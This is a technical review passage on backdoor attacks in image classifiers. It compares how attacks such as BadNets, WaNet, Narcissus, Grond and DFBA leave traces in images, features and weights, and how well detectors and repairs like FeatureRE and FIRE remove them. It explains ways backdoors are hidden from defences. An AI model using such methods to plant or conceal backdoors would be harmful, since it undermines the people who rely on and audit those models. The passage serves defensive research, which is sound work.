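Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks kept poisoned images from forming a separate group in feature space, but a defender can also examine the triggered images or the model's weights. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) examined all three for traces of backdoors. The researchers ran ten attacks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Most attacks used poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, and the experiments included 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models in total. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Small. Two of the four researchers had helped design Grond, one of the ten attacks.

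### What the measures compute

The feature measures use the penultimate layer. Tajalli and colleagues calculate the silhouette score with clean and poisoned training images as the two groups. A score near 1 means the poisoned images are well separated from the clean ones, and a score near 0 means the two groups overlap.

A sliced-Wasserstein distance compares two sets of points one direction at a time. Projecting the images onto a direction turns each into a single number. If $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest numbers for $n$ clean and $n$ triggered images, the squared distance along that direction is

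$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)^2$$

The Wasserstein distance between the lists 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 is 3. Tajalli and colleagues apply a version of this distance to test images, concentrating on directions that help the classifier tell classes apart. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes an attack, the Wasserstein Backdoor, that trains the model to keep the Wasserstein distance small. According to that paper, keeping it small may not reduce the paper's own measure of how far the backdoor departs from the ordinary task.

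Tajalli and colleagues introduce the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI), which groups poisoned images by their original class. Let $B$ be the clean images of the target class and $P_p$ the poisoned images from class $p$. For each class $p$, the index is

$$\frac{S(B)+S(P_p)}{M(B,P_p)}$$

where $S$ is a group's average distance from its own centre and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. CDBI is the average over the original classes, and a high value means that poisoned images overlap with the target class. If the two groups have spreads of 2 and 1, the index is 0.5 when their centres are 6 apart and 1.5 when they are 2 apart.

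Two more measures concern channels, the maps that a network's filters produce. Channel influence is an upper limit on how much a channel's output can change for a given change in its input, and computing it requires only the network's weights. It comes from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), which uses it to find and remove channels that may respond strongly to a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues describe it as influence on later layers, but it is defined as a limit on the channel's sensitivity to its input.

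Trigger-activated change requires the trigger as well. For channel $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert f_k(x')-f_k(x)\rVert$$

where $D$ is a set of clean images, $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger, and $f_k$ gives the channel's output. Tajalli and colleagues report the highest channel influence in any layer, but the highest trigger-activated change only in the last convolutional layer.

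### Ten attacks on one network

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, except for DFBA, which uses no poisoned data. The pixel change is the root mean square at test time on a scale of 0 to 255, calculated from the errors Tajalli and colleagues report. A higher value means a larger footprint for every footprint measure except CDBI, where it means a smaller one.

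| Attack | Success | Pixel change | Silhouette | Sliced-Wasserstein | CDBI | Channel influence | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | – | – | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets | 100% | 13 | 0.507 | 2.01 | 0.574 | 6.59 | 3.90 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 23 | 0.473 | 2.05 | 0.738 | 6.49 | 3.05 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 7 | 0.382 | 1.83 | 0.641 | 6.33 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 2 | 0.500 | 1.91 | 0.640 | 9.42 | 8.50 |
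| Adaptive-Patch | 30.1% | 31 | 0.254 | 0.765 | 1.29 | 10.7 | 6.44 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 53.9% | 23 | 0.231 | 1.15 | 1.66 | 5.60 | 2.14 |
| DFST | 100% | 51 | 0.519 | 2.26 | 0.650 | 6.16 | 6.41 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 46 | 0.491 | 2.23 | 0.767 | 7.37 | 6.23 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 7 | 0.435 | 1.82 | 0.868 | 3.60 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 100% | 14 | – | 15.2 | – | 17.8 | 413 |

The attacker's access varies between attacks. The attacker only poisons data in BadNets, Blend, the two adaptive attacks and Narcissus, controls training in WaNet, BppAttack, DFST and Grond, and edits a finished model in DFBA. Because of these differences, the table shows where each attack leaves traces but doesn't compare the attacks fairly.

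DFST, the sunset attack, has "deep feature space" in its title, yet its poisoned images are about as easy to separate from clean ones as those of BadNets. Their silhouette scores, 0.519 and 0.507, are too close to rank the two attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four other attacks with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 2.9%, or about 0.015 here. DFST's high score doesn't mean that its design failed, because Cheng and colleagues' detoxification makes the network rely on more complex features without pulling the features of a dog image with the sunset trigger towards those of an ordinary truck.

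BppAttack barely changes the picture, but its silhouette score is close to that of BadNets. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a trigger changes few pixel values, the network needs more influential features to detect it. The trigger-activated changes fit this idea, since they are more than twice as large for WaNet and BppAttack as for BadNets and Blend.

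WaNet's silhouette score is lower than Grond's, which suggests that its poisoned images are better hidden, but CDBI ranks the two attacks in the opposite order. WaNet's poisoned images split into clusters by original class, and the silhouette score treats these clusters as one loose group, even if each is clearly separate from the target class.

Tajalli and colleagues calculated both scores on t-SNE maps, which reduce the 512 features of each image to a point in two dimensions. This is a further weakness because the scores depend on distances, which t-SNE doesn't preserve, although it tends to keep close neighbours together. When they recalculated CDBI from the original features, the new ranking of the attacks had a correlation with the t-SNE ranking of only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100, but 0.84 on Imagenette. They don't report the same check for the silhouette score.

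The feature measures also cover only one layer. Jebreel and colleagues often found the largest gap between clean and triggered images before the penultimate layer, so an attack that looks well hidden in this table might be easy to detect at an earlier layer.

### Why a failed backdoor looks well hidden

Adaptive-Blend has the lowest silhouette score in the table, but it succeeded on only 53.9% of triggered images. If a network ignores the trigger, an image of a dog with the trigger keeps the features of a dog. The feature measures then show little difference between triggered and clean images because the backdoor is weak.

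The sliced-Wasserstein distance is especially misleading in this situation because it partly depends on whether the attack works. On CIFAR-10, the three ResNet-18 models with success rates below 70% also have the three smallest distances. On Imagenette, BppAttack at 0.3% poisoning succeeded 1% of the time and had a distance of 0.04. If the measure compared triggered images only with clean images of the target class, a failed attack should give a large distance, since the triggered images would still be far from that class. The tiny distance suggests that the comparison is with clean images of all classes, which is how *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) defines the penalty in the Wasserstein Backdoor. Under that comparison, a successful backdoor can hardly avoid a large distance, because it moves images of every class into one.

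WaNet gives more direct evidence because Tajalli and colleagues changed nothing but the random seed. Over five runs, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two weaker backdoors had smaller footprints. On a combined channel measure called TUP, these two scored 5.5 and 6.6, while the others scored between 8.9 and 9.6. TUP divides each channel's trigger-activated change by that of the corresponding channel in a clean model, then multiplies the result by channel influence. (It matches channels by position, although channels in the same position in two separately trained networks need not detect the same thing.)

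The adaptive attacks can succeed and still have low silhouette scores. At 0.3% poisoning, the rate that Qi and colleagues used, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 87.9% of the time with a score of 0.149, and Adaptive-Patch 92.2% of the time with a score of 0.050. Their sliced-Wasserstein distances were 2.10 and 1.91, close to that of BadNets in the table. At 5% poisoning, Xu and colleagues obtained 99.7% success with Adaptive-Blend on the same kind of network. The 53.9% in the table may therefore reflect differences in set-up more than an inherent trade-off between hiding and success.

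Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks explained their main rankings. They removed models with success rates below 60%, which left 61 of the 76, and then those below 80%, which left 51. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in images, Adaptive-Patch in features and Grond in weights. However, the stricter limit left only one model each for Adaptive-Patch and Grond, so the team trained each attack another 14 times with the settings of its surviving model. Including the original runs, the Adaptive-Patch models had success rates of at least 71.5% and silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20. The lowest silhouette score among 28 models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack was 0.37.

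That comparison favours Adaptive-Patch, because it used 0.3% poisoning and the other models used 5%. Lowering the poisoning rate to 0.3% reduced BadNets' silhouette score from 0.507 to 0.355 and Blend's from 0.473 to 0.276. Adaptive-Patch was still better hidden by this measure, but by less. Narcissus, which was not among the 28 models, scored −0.007 at 0.3% poisoning and succeeded 98.9% of the time.

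### Where Narcissus, Grond and DFBA leave traces

*Narcissus* (2022) presents a clean-label attack that requires only examples of the target class. The paper claims that the attack works when 0.05% of the training data or less is poisoned. Its trigger pattern exploits features of the target class. The altered training images are real members of that class, which helps explain why they blend in with the others at low poisoning rates. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attacker has to alter half of the class, and the silhouette score is almost as high as that of BadNets.

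Narcissus leaves its clearest traces in the images. Its typical pixel change on CIFAR-10 was 16 in training and 46 at test time. Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the footprints within each dataset by percentile, with 0 as the smallest. Across all its models, Narcissus averaged the 89th percentile for images, the highest of the ten attacks, but only the 37th for features and the 38th for weights.

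Xu and colleagues introduced Grond, in which the attacker adds a faint pattern to correctly labeled images and also controls training. During training, the attacker repeatedly weakens the most sensitive channels, which spreads the backdoor over many channels. Xu and colleagues suggest that hiding a backdoor in the images and weights also hides it in feature space. At 5% poisoning, any such effect is small: Grond's silhouette score was 0.435, compared with 0.473 for Blend, which is not designed to hide its features. The plot they offer as evidence uses 0.5% poisoning, a rate at which other attacks' poisoned images may also be harder to separate.

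Grond's channel influence of 3.60 is well below the clean model's 6.09. Grond also scored lower than the clean model on Imagenette (3.14 versus 5.31), but slightly higher on TinyImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal value and don't test a detector that looks for low values. But a defender would compare a suspicious model with clean ones and might notice that its channels are unusually insensitive.

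*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduces DFBA, which needs no data or training, only a finished model whose weights the attacker can edit. The edits create a path of one neuron per layer that responds to the trigger and carries the signal to the output. Cao and colleagues report a 100% success rate and an accuracy loss below 3%. They also prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that certain detectors can't find the backdoor and that fine-tuning can't remove it.

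Concentrating the backdoor in so few neurons makes it stand out in the weights. On CIFAR-10, DFBA's trigger-activated change was 413, and the next highest was 10.7. TUP mostly doesn't capture this because it averages over all channels in the last convolutional layer, and DFBA's TUP score is 10.2, lower than BadNets' 16.2. When Xu and colleagues removed the most sensitive channels, DFBA's success rate fell to 9.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 10.1%, so either the proof's assumptions did not hold in this test or the attack was set up differently.

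### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their feature footprints on each of the three architectures. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of attack pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 was 0.73, so about 24 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. Between ResNet-18 and ViT-Small it was 0.35, so about 19 pairs were in the same order.

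| Attack | ViT-Small success | Silhouette, ResNet-18 | Silhouette, ViT-Small | Sliced-Wasserstein, ResNet-18 | Sliced-Wasserstein, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.507 | 0.263 | 2.01 | 2.72 |
| Blend | 99.0% | 0.473 | 0.433 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| WaNet | 22.1% | 0.382 | 0.195 | 1.83 | 0.29 |
| BppAttack | 3.5% | 0.500 | 0.174 | 1.91 | 0.02 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 23.4% | 0.254 | 0.220 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
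| Adaptive-Blend | 83.5% | 0.231 | 0.296 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 0.491 | 0.467 | 2.23 | 3.43 |
| Grond | 100% | 0.435 | 0.375 | 1.82 | 2.11 |

Failed attacks account for part of the disagreement. WaNet and BppAttack have the two lowest values on ViT-Small by both measures, but neither produced a useful backdoor there. BadNets, Blend, Narcissus and Grond succeeded more than 90% of the time on both networks. Sliced-Wasserstein distance ranks these four in the same order on both networks, except that BadNets and Blend swap places. By silhouette score, however, BadNets is the most separated of the four on one network and the least on the other. Architecture may therefore also have an effect, but four attacks are too few to say much about it.

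ViT-Small is also a weak representative of vision transformers. Tajalli and colleagues trained it from scratch, and it reached 80.6% clean accuracy, compared with 94.7% for ResNet-18. A large pretrained transformer might learn WaNet's distortion more easily.

The channel measures don't work on transformers, which have no convolutional channels. To use Grond on them, Xu and colleagues instead weakened attention heads, the parts that combine information from different areas of the picture. On a larger transformer, ViT-Base, Grond succeeded on 98.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and on at least 98.1% after any of three kinds of fine-tuning. But they allowed the trigger to be twice as strong as in the convolutional networks, and they tried no other attack on transformers. So the results don't show whether Grond is especially hard to remove or whether these transformers are hard to repair after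 any attack.

### Do small footprints go together?

If hiding a backdoor in one place hid it everywhere, different measures would rank the attacks in much the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole attacks rather than individual models, because models with the same attack tend to have similar footprints.

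| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Images with images | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights with weights | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Images with features | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Images with weights | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with weights | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Attacks with smaller footprints in feature space also tend to have smaller footprints in the weights. Failed backdoors account for part of this correlation, but it is still 0.29 (interval 0.13 to 0.43) after excluding models below 60% success. This is far too weak for a defender to infer one footprint from the other. At 0.3% poisoning, Adaptive-Patch had a silhouette score of only 0.050 but a channel influence of 9.91, far above the clean model's value, although channel influence varies considerably between training runs.

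There is no sign that hiding the features also makes the trigger less visible. Tajalli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which attacks with faint triggers leave larger traces in the weights. The average correlation is negative, but its interval includes zero. Some pairs of measures show a clear negative relationship, but ten attacks aren't enough to establish a general trade-off.

Some measures agree because they overlap. CDBI uses the same t-SNE map as the silhouette score, and TUP is built from the other two channel measures. Without CDBI, TUP and a redundant pixel measure, correlations between measures of the same space (images, features or weights) still exceeded correlations between measures of different spaces, by 0.35 on average instead of 0.50.

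Across backdoored models, Tajalli and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between channel influence and trigger-activated change. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* reports a strong correlation, but it compares channels rather than models. Both results can hold, because the most sensitive channels in a model can be the ones that react to its trigger even if the model with the highest channel influence isn't the one that reacts most.

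*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training* (2025) measures how much information the features carry as training proceeds. By this measure, BadNets is among the hardest of six attacks to notice, contrary to the usual view and despite its visible patch.

### Do defences exploit these traces?

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to test whether attacks with smaller footprints evaded them better, adjusting for the dataset and each attack's success rate without a defence. The association was strongest when the defence and the measure were based on the same thing. Image measures were most closely related to the results of defences that reconstruct a trigger, feature measures to those of feature detectors, and channel measures to those of pruning and repair. No measure predicted the results of every defence. These findings support the idea that footprints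 matter in practice, but a defence may also fail because its threshold is poorly chosen, even when the attack leaves a clear trace.

Tests by Xu and colleagues show that a backdoor that is hard to find in feature space can still be weakened by changing the network's weights. They ran twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10 against nine defences that prune or fine-tune the network. For every attack, at least one defence cut the success rate below 60%. Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 99.6% of the time after sensitive channels were pruned, but one fine-tuning method cut its success rate to 1.2% while lowering clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced DFST's success rate from 100% to 2.1%.

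Grond kept a success rate of at least 80% against all nine defences on ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate. On DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the most effective fine-tuning defence cut its success rate to 23.9% when the trigger was designed on ResNet-18 and to 16.9% when it was designed on DenseNet-121. Even an attack designed to hide in the images, features and weights may therefore depend heavily on the architecture to survive defences.

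## Can a backdoor be found and removed by working on features?

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually can't search its training images for poisoned ones, because they have only the model and perhaps a few clean images. They can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then change the model so that it no longer responds to the trigger. Both steps can work on pixels or on features.

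### Why a search for a small patch misses styles and warps

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for a patch. For each class $t$, it takes some clean images $x$ and looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that solve

$$\min_{m,p}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,t\big) \quad\text{with } m \text{ small}$$

where the loss $L$ is low when the model predicts $t$. The expression inside $f$ is the formula for a BadNets patch. A large enough patch can push images into any class, even in a clean model, so the size of the mask is what gives the backdoor away. If a few pixels are enough for "truck" and every other class needs a large area, "truck" is probably the target class.

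This search is poorly suited to triggers such as a warp or a sunset style. These triggers change almost every pixel, so the mask can't be small. The change also differs from image to image, so no fixed pattern $p$ reproduces it. Dropping the size limit doesn't help, because the search would then find whole-image patterns that fool clean models too.

Wang, Mei and colleagues measured the problem in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), which introduces FeatureRE, a detector that searches in feature space. For each of four attacks, they tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of networks each detector correctly classified as backdoored or clean. The first four detectors limit their search only in pixel space.

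| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Image filter | 83% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| IAD | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm made no mistakes on the patch, but for the filter it labeled every network clean. It scored 50% there because half of the networks were clean.

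### Searching in feature space

FeatureRE assumes that a trigger sets a small group of features to the same values in every image, whatever else the picture shows. The features $a$ of triggered images then lie in the set

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot q\}$$

where $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and $q$ holds the values that the trigger produces. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. They reason that the trigger works on dogs and ships alike, so the features that signal it shouldn't depend on the ones that describe the dog or the ship.

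The evidence given for the assumption is a set of plots of six backdoored networks. In most triggered images, the 3% of neurons that matter most to the backdoor have about the same overall activation. This is weaker than the assumption, because two images can have the same overall activation even if the individual neurons have quite different values.

The defender needs the model's weights and ten clean images of each class. For each suspected target class, the search goes as follows:

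1. Split the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part, $A$, and the rest, $B$.
2. Train a second network, $F$, to alter the clean images, and let $q$ be the average of the altered images' selected features.
3. Adjust $F$ and $m$ until $B$ predicts the suspected class when $q$ replaces the selected features of a clean image. The altered images must stay close to the originals, their selected features must hardly vary, and $m$ may select only about 5% of all features.
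4. Flag the model if the replacement sends more than 80% of clean images to the suspected class.

$F$ can imitate a warp or a style because it can bend or recolour each picture differently. The limits on the features replace the small-mask limit used in Neural Cleanse.

Over six combinations of dataset and attack, FeatureRE classified 93% of the models correctly on average. In smaller tests, it scored 90% on an all-to-all attack and 85% on a clean-label attack. Accuracy dropped when the defender had fewer than ten images per class. It also dropped when FeatureRE split the network at an earlier layer, from 94.75% at the last convolutional layer to 86.5% at the ninth. The critical layer, where Jebreel and colleagues found triggered and clean images easiest to tell apart, is often earlier than the last one. But FeatureRE needs features that respond to the trigger and to little else, and Wang,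 Mei and colleagues argue that deep layers separate these from other features better.

FeatureRE's search seems to work even when its assumption doesn't fully hold. Yang and colleagues found that IAD's triggers produce some of the target class's own features, yet FeatureRE detected 19 of the 20 IAD backdoors.

Once FeatureRE has found the mask, it repairs the model by reversing the sign of the selected features. In five tests with filters, WaNet and IAD, this cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%. Average clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, and the largest loss was 0.6 points, on GTSRB. But the success rate counts only the triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, so a repaired model with a low rate could still assign triggered images to other wrong classes.

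An attacker who controls training can try to break the assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a penalty that ties the trigger's features to those of ordinary images, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack still succeeded on 93.7% of triggered images, but clean accuracy was 87.4%, seven percentage points lower than with an ordinary BadNets attack. Wang, Mei and colleagues take the lower clean accuracy as confirmation that an attacker can't mix the two kinds of features without damaging the model, but a test of one penalty on one network can't establish that.

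### Estimating the shift that the trigger causes

Tajalli and colleagues used the trigger-activated change of a feature to measure a backdoor's footprint. A defender who knew this change would know exactly what to undo, but calculating it requires the trigger. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues estimate the change at the penultimate layer from clean images alone, without reconstructing the trigger.

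For each class $k$, they look for the shortest shift $v_k$ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{v_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert v_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x_i)+v_k\big)\ge 0$$

for every clean image $x_i$ and every other class $j$. This is the condition that any trigger has to meet, applied to all the images at once. (The published version leaves out the biases.) For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class problem has just nine conditions and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

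With only two classes, the length of the shortest shift is $M/\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert$, where $M$ is the largest lead that class $j$ has over class $k$ in any image. If $M$ is 12 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 3, the shortest shift has length 4. If poisoned training then adds a backdoor direction that lengthens the difference to 5 without changing clean images' scores, the shortest shift falls to 2.4. The target class should therefore need an unusually short shift.

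To find that class, Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each shift's length is from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below average for six attacks, and no other class was more than 0.55 below. They set the threshold at 2 below average for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and at 3.5 for TinyImageNet, and identified the target class in all 18 backdoored models in their main test. The shortest shift in a clean CIFAR-10 model was 1.48 below average. They report only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate how often the method would falsely flag a clean model.

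Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a single target class. The threshold makes this a strict requirement on CIFAR-10. If two of the ten classes have equally short shifts and the other eight shifts are identical, the two lie exactly 2 standard deviations below average, or less if the other eight vary, so neither would cross the threshold.

The repair fine-tunes the network on clean images and their correct labels $y_i$, with and without the target class's shift $v_t$:

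$$\min\ \frac1n\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W(h(x_i)+v_t)+b),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second trains the network to classify a dog as a dog even after its features have moved in the trigger's direction. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender needs 5% of the training set, or an equally large sample of similar images. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, compared with 100 for FeatureRE.

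The next table compares this method with FT-SAM and SAU, two fine-tuning methods that don't involve finding the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, averaged over six attacks.

| Test | No repair | Iwahana and colleagues | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7%, 93.7% | 2.4%, 92.2% | 2.0%, 92.9% | 1.1%, 90.0% |
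| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5%, 92.2% | 1.7%, 89.4% | 6.5%, 90.3% | 2.6%, 88.2% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.0%, 94.2% | 2.4%, 93.9% | 34.1%, 94.6% | 0.1%, 92.9% |

The method is more consistent than FT-SAM, which did poorly on GTSRB, and SAU, which lowered clean accuracy more in every row. Iwahana and colleagues write that on ResNet-50 it beats all the other defences on both measures, but FT-SAM kept more clean accuracy there. The method's worst result was against BadNets, the oldest attack in the comparison, which still succeeded on 10.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images after the repair to ResNet-18.

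They justify using the shortest shift by arguing that attackers keep triggers small, so the change in features must be small too. Their plot for CIFAR-10 does show the estimated shift closely matching the real one, so the estimate may be good for these attacks. But the argument for it is weak, because training can amplify one altered pixel into a large difference in features, as it did in Tran and colleagues' experiments. An attacker might make the estimate worse by training the network to respond to the trigger with a longer or less direct shift.

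### Correcting features at run time

Both of these repairs change the model, which an operator may be unable to do once it is in use. Refusing to classify suspicious images isn't always an option either, since a self-driving car must still classify a stop sign with a sticker on it. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects the features of each suspicious image as it passes through the network.

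They first tested the idea with known triggers. At five points in the network, they averaged the difference between the features of 100 images with and without the trigger. At each of these points, they subtracted this average from the features of other triggered images. The table shows how many triggered CIFAR-10 images a ResNet-18 classified correctly after this subtraction.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | After first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
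|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blend | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| IAD | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

Blend adds nearly the same thing to every picture, so the first layer's features all shift in nearly the same way and one subtraction undoes it. A warp changes every picture differently, and the network doesn't turn these changes into a common shift until the end of the second block. Repairing later than necessary is also harmful, because later layers discard the features of the pictured object once they have detected the trigger. The best layer for repair can therefore be earlier than the best layer for detection. With the best layer for each attack, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10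 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, though Ahlers and colleagues say more than half. The worst case was IAD on GTSRB, at 13.4 points below clean accuracy.

In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger. FIRE requires a few clean images, access to the features while the model is running, and a separate detector that flags suspicious images. Ahlers and colleagues used 100 clean images by default, but in a test on CIFAR-10, more than about 10 made little difference for most attacks. At each of the five points, FIRE keeps running averages and estimates the trigger's direction as

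$$b = \tfrac12\big(\bar h_{\text{flagged}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}\big)+\tfrac12\big(\bar h_{\text{flagged}}-\bar h_{\text{altered}}\big)$$

where $\bar h_{\text{altered}}$ is the average for blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged images. The second half relies on a finding that such changes damage a trigger's features more than those of real objects. When a flagged image arrives, FIRE updates the averages, subtracts $b$ at the earliest point and lets the rest of the network finish. If the predicted label changes, FIRE accepts the new one. If not, it tries the next point, and it keeps the original label if no correction changes it.

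The first flagged image gives a poor estimate, because the difference between one picture and the clean average is mostly that picture's own content. Further images average this out. By the tenth, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 42.3% for WaNet on GTSRB to 88.7% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. For three attacks on GTSRB, however, accuracy was lower at the tenth image than at the first, and for IAD it fell from 71.2% to 61.9%. FIRE was more accurate in all 21 combinations than ZIP, which cleans the image itself with a diffusion model. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image and ZIP about 1.4 seconds or more. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads its edges, took 3 to 5 milliseconds and did better than FIRE against FTrojan in two of the three set-ups.

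FIRE doesn't reduce accuracy on images that the detector doesn't flag, since it leaves them alone. It can reduce accuracy on clean images that the detector flags by mistake. If the model had classified such an image correctly, any change of label is an error, and FIRE searches five layers for such a change. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but they tested whether clean images in the flagged stream worsen the estimate of the direction. When 20% of the stream was clean, accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images fell by 4.3 percentage points on average.

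A real stream of flagged images could contain far more clean images than that. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 images carry the trigger, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1.34% of clean images, the rate Jebreel and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. It would flag about 134 clean images along with the 10 triggered ones, so 93% of the flagged images would be clean. FIRE's results apply to a detector with very few false alarms or to a model under frequent attack.

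### When other inputs still work

Most of the repair results so far, including Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning results, measure how often the original trigger still works. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this is the wrong test. A network compresses many different pictures into similar features, so other changes to an image, which they call alternative triggers, could move its features in the same direction as the original trigger does.

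They estimate the direction $d$ by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, much as Ahlers and colleagues did. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$ without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This confirms that moving features along $d$ is enough to activate the backdoor, at least in that network.

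Next, they repaired backdoored networks using two fine-tuning methods. BAN disturbs the network's neurons during fine-tuning, and NAD makes the network's internal attention patterns match those of a clean network. They then searched for small changes to each image that would both produce the target class and move the features along $d$. The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
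|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| IAD | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Nearly all of these repairs passed the usual test. Abad, Franch and colleagues also gave the defender the original trigger and retrained the network on triggered images with correct labels. The original trigger then mostly stopped working, except for IAD, but alternative triggers often still worked. Even after retraining on the alternative triggers themselves, new alternative triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

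These results don't show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor. Clean networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Abad, Franch and colleagues checked that the original triggers fail on clean networks, but they don't report running the same search on one. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor's direction $d$ reached the target class for at least 97% of images in the unrepaired BadNets, Blend and WaNet models on CIFAR-10, so the search may not need $d$.

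Movement along $d$ isn't decisive evidence either, because $d$ points towards the target class, and any change that makes the network predict that class must move the features at least partly in that direction. The paper defines the "backdoor region" as all features that the network assigns to the target class, which would include those of real trucks. According to its abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers are inevitable, but the text states no theorem and gives an argument that depends on several assumptions about the network.

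The practical threat also differs from an ordinary backdoor's, because the attacker has to compute a separate change for each image, as with most adversarial examples. Abad, Franch and colleagues say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single alternative trigger that worked on many images and models, and they leave the search for one to future work.

Even so, a low success rate for the original trigger shows only that this trigger rarely produces the target class. A better test of a repair would also measure whether moving features along the old direction still changes the prediction, and whether other inputs that produce the target class are easier to find than in a clean network of the same design. It should also report accuracy on triggered images, as Ahlers and colleagues do, to catch repairs that replace one wrong label with another.

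Both FeatureRE and Iwahana and colleagues' method would have to pass this test. The second might do well because it trains the network to resist a shift in feature space instead of a particular picture. But it computes the shift only once, before fine-tuning, and the network might have a different weak direction afterwards. Recomputing the shortest shift in the repaired model would be an easy first check.

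### Backdoors that inspection may never find

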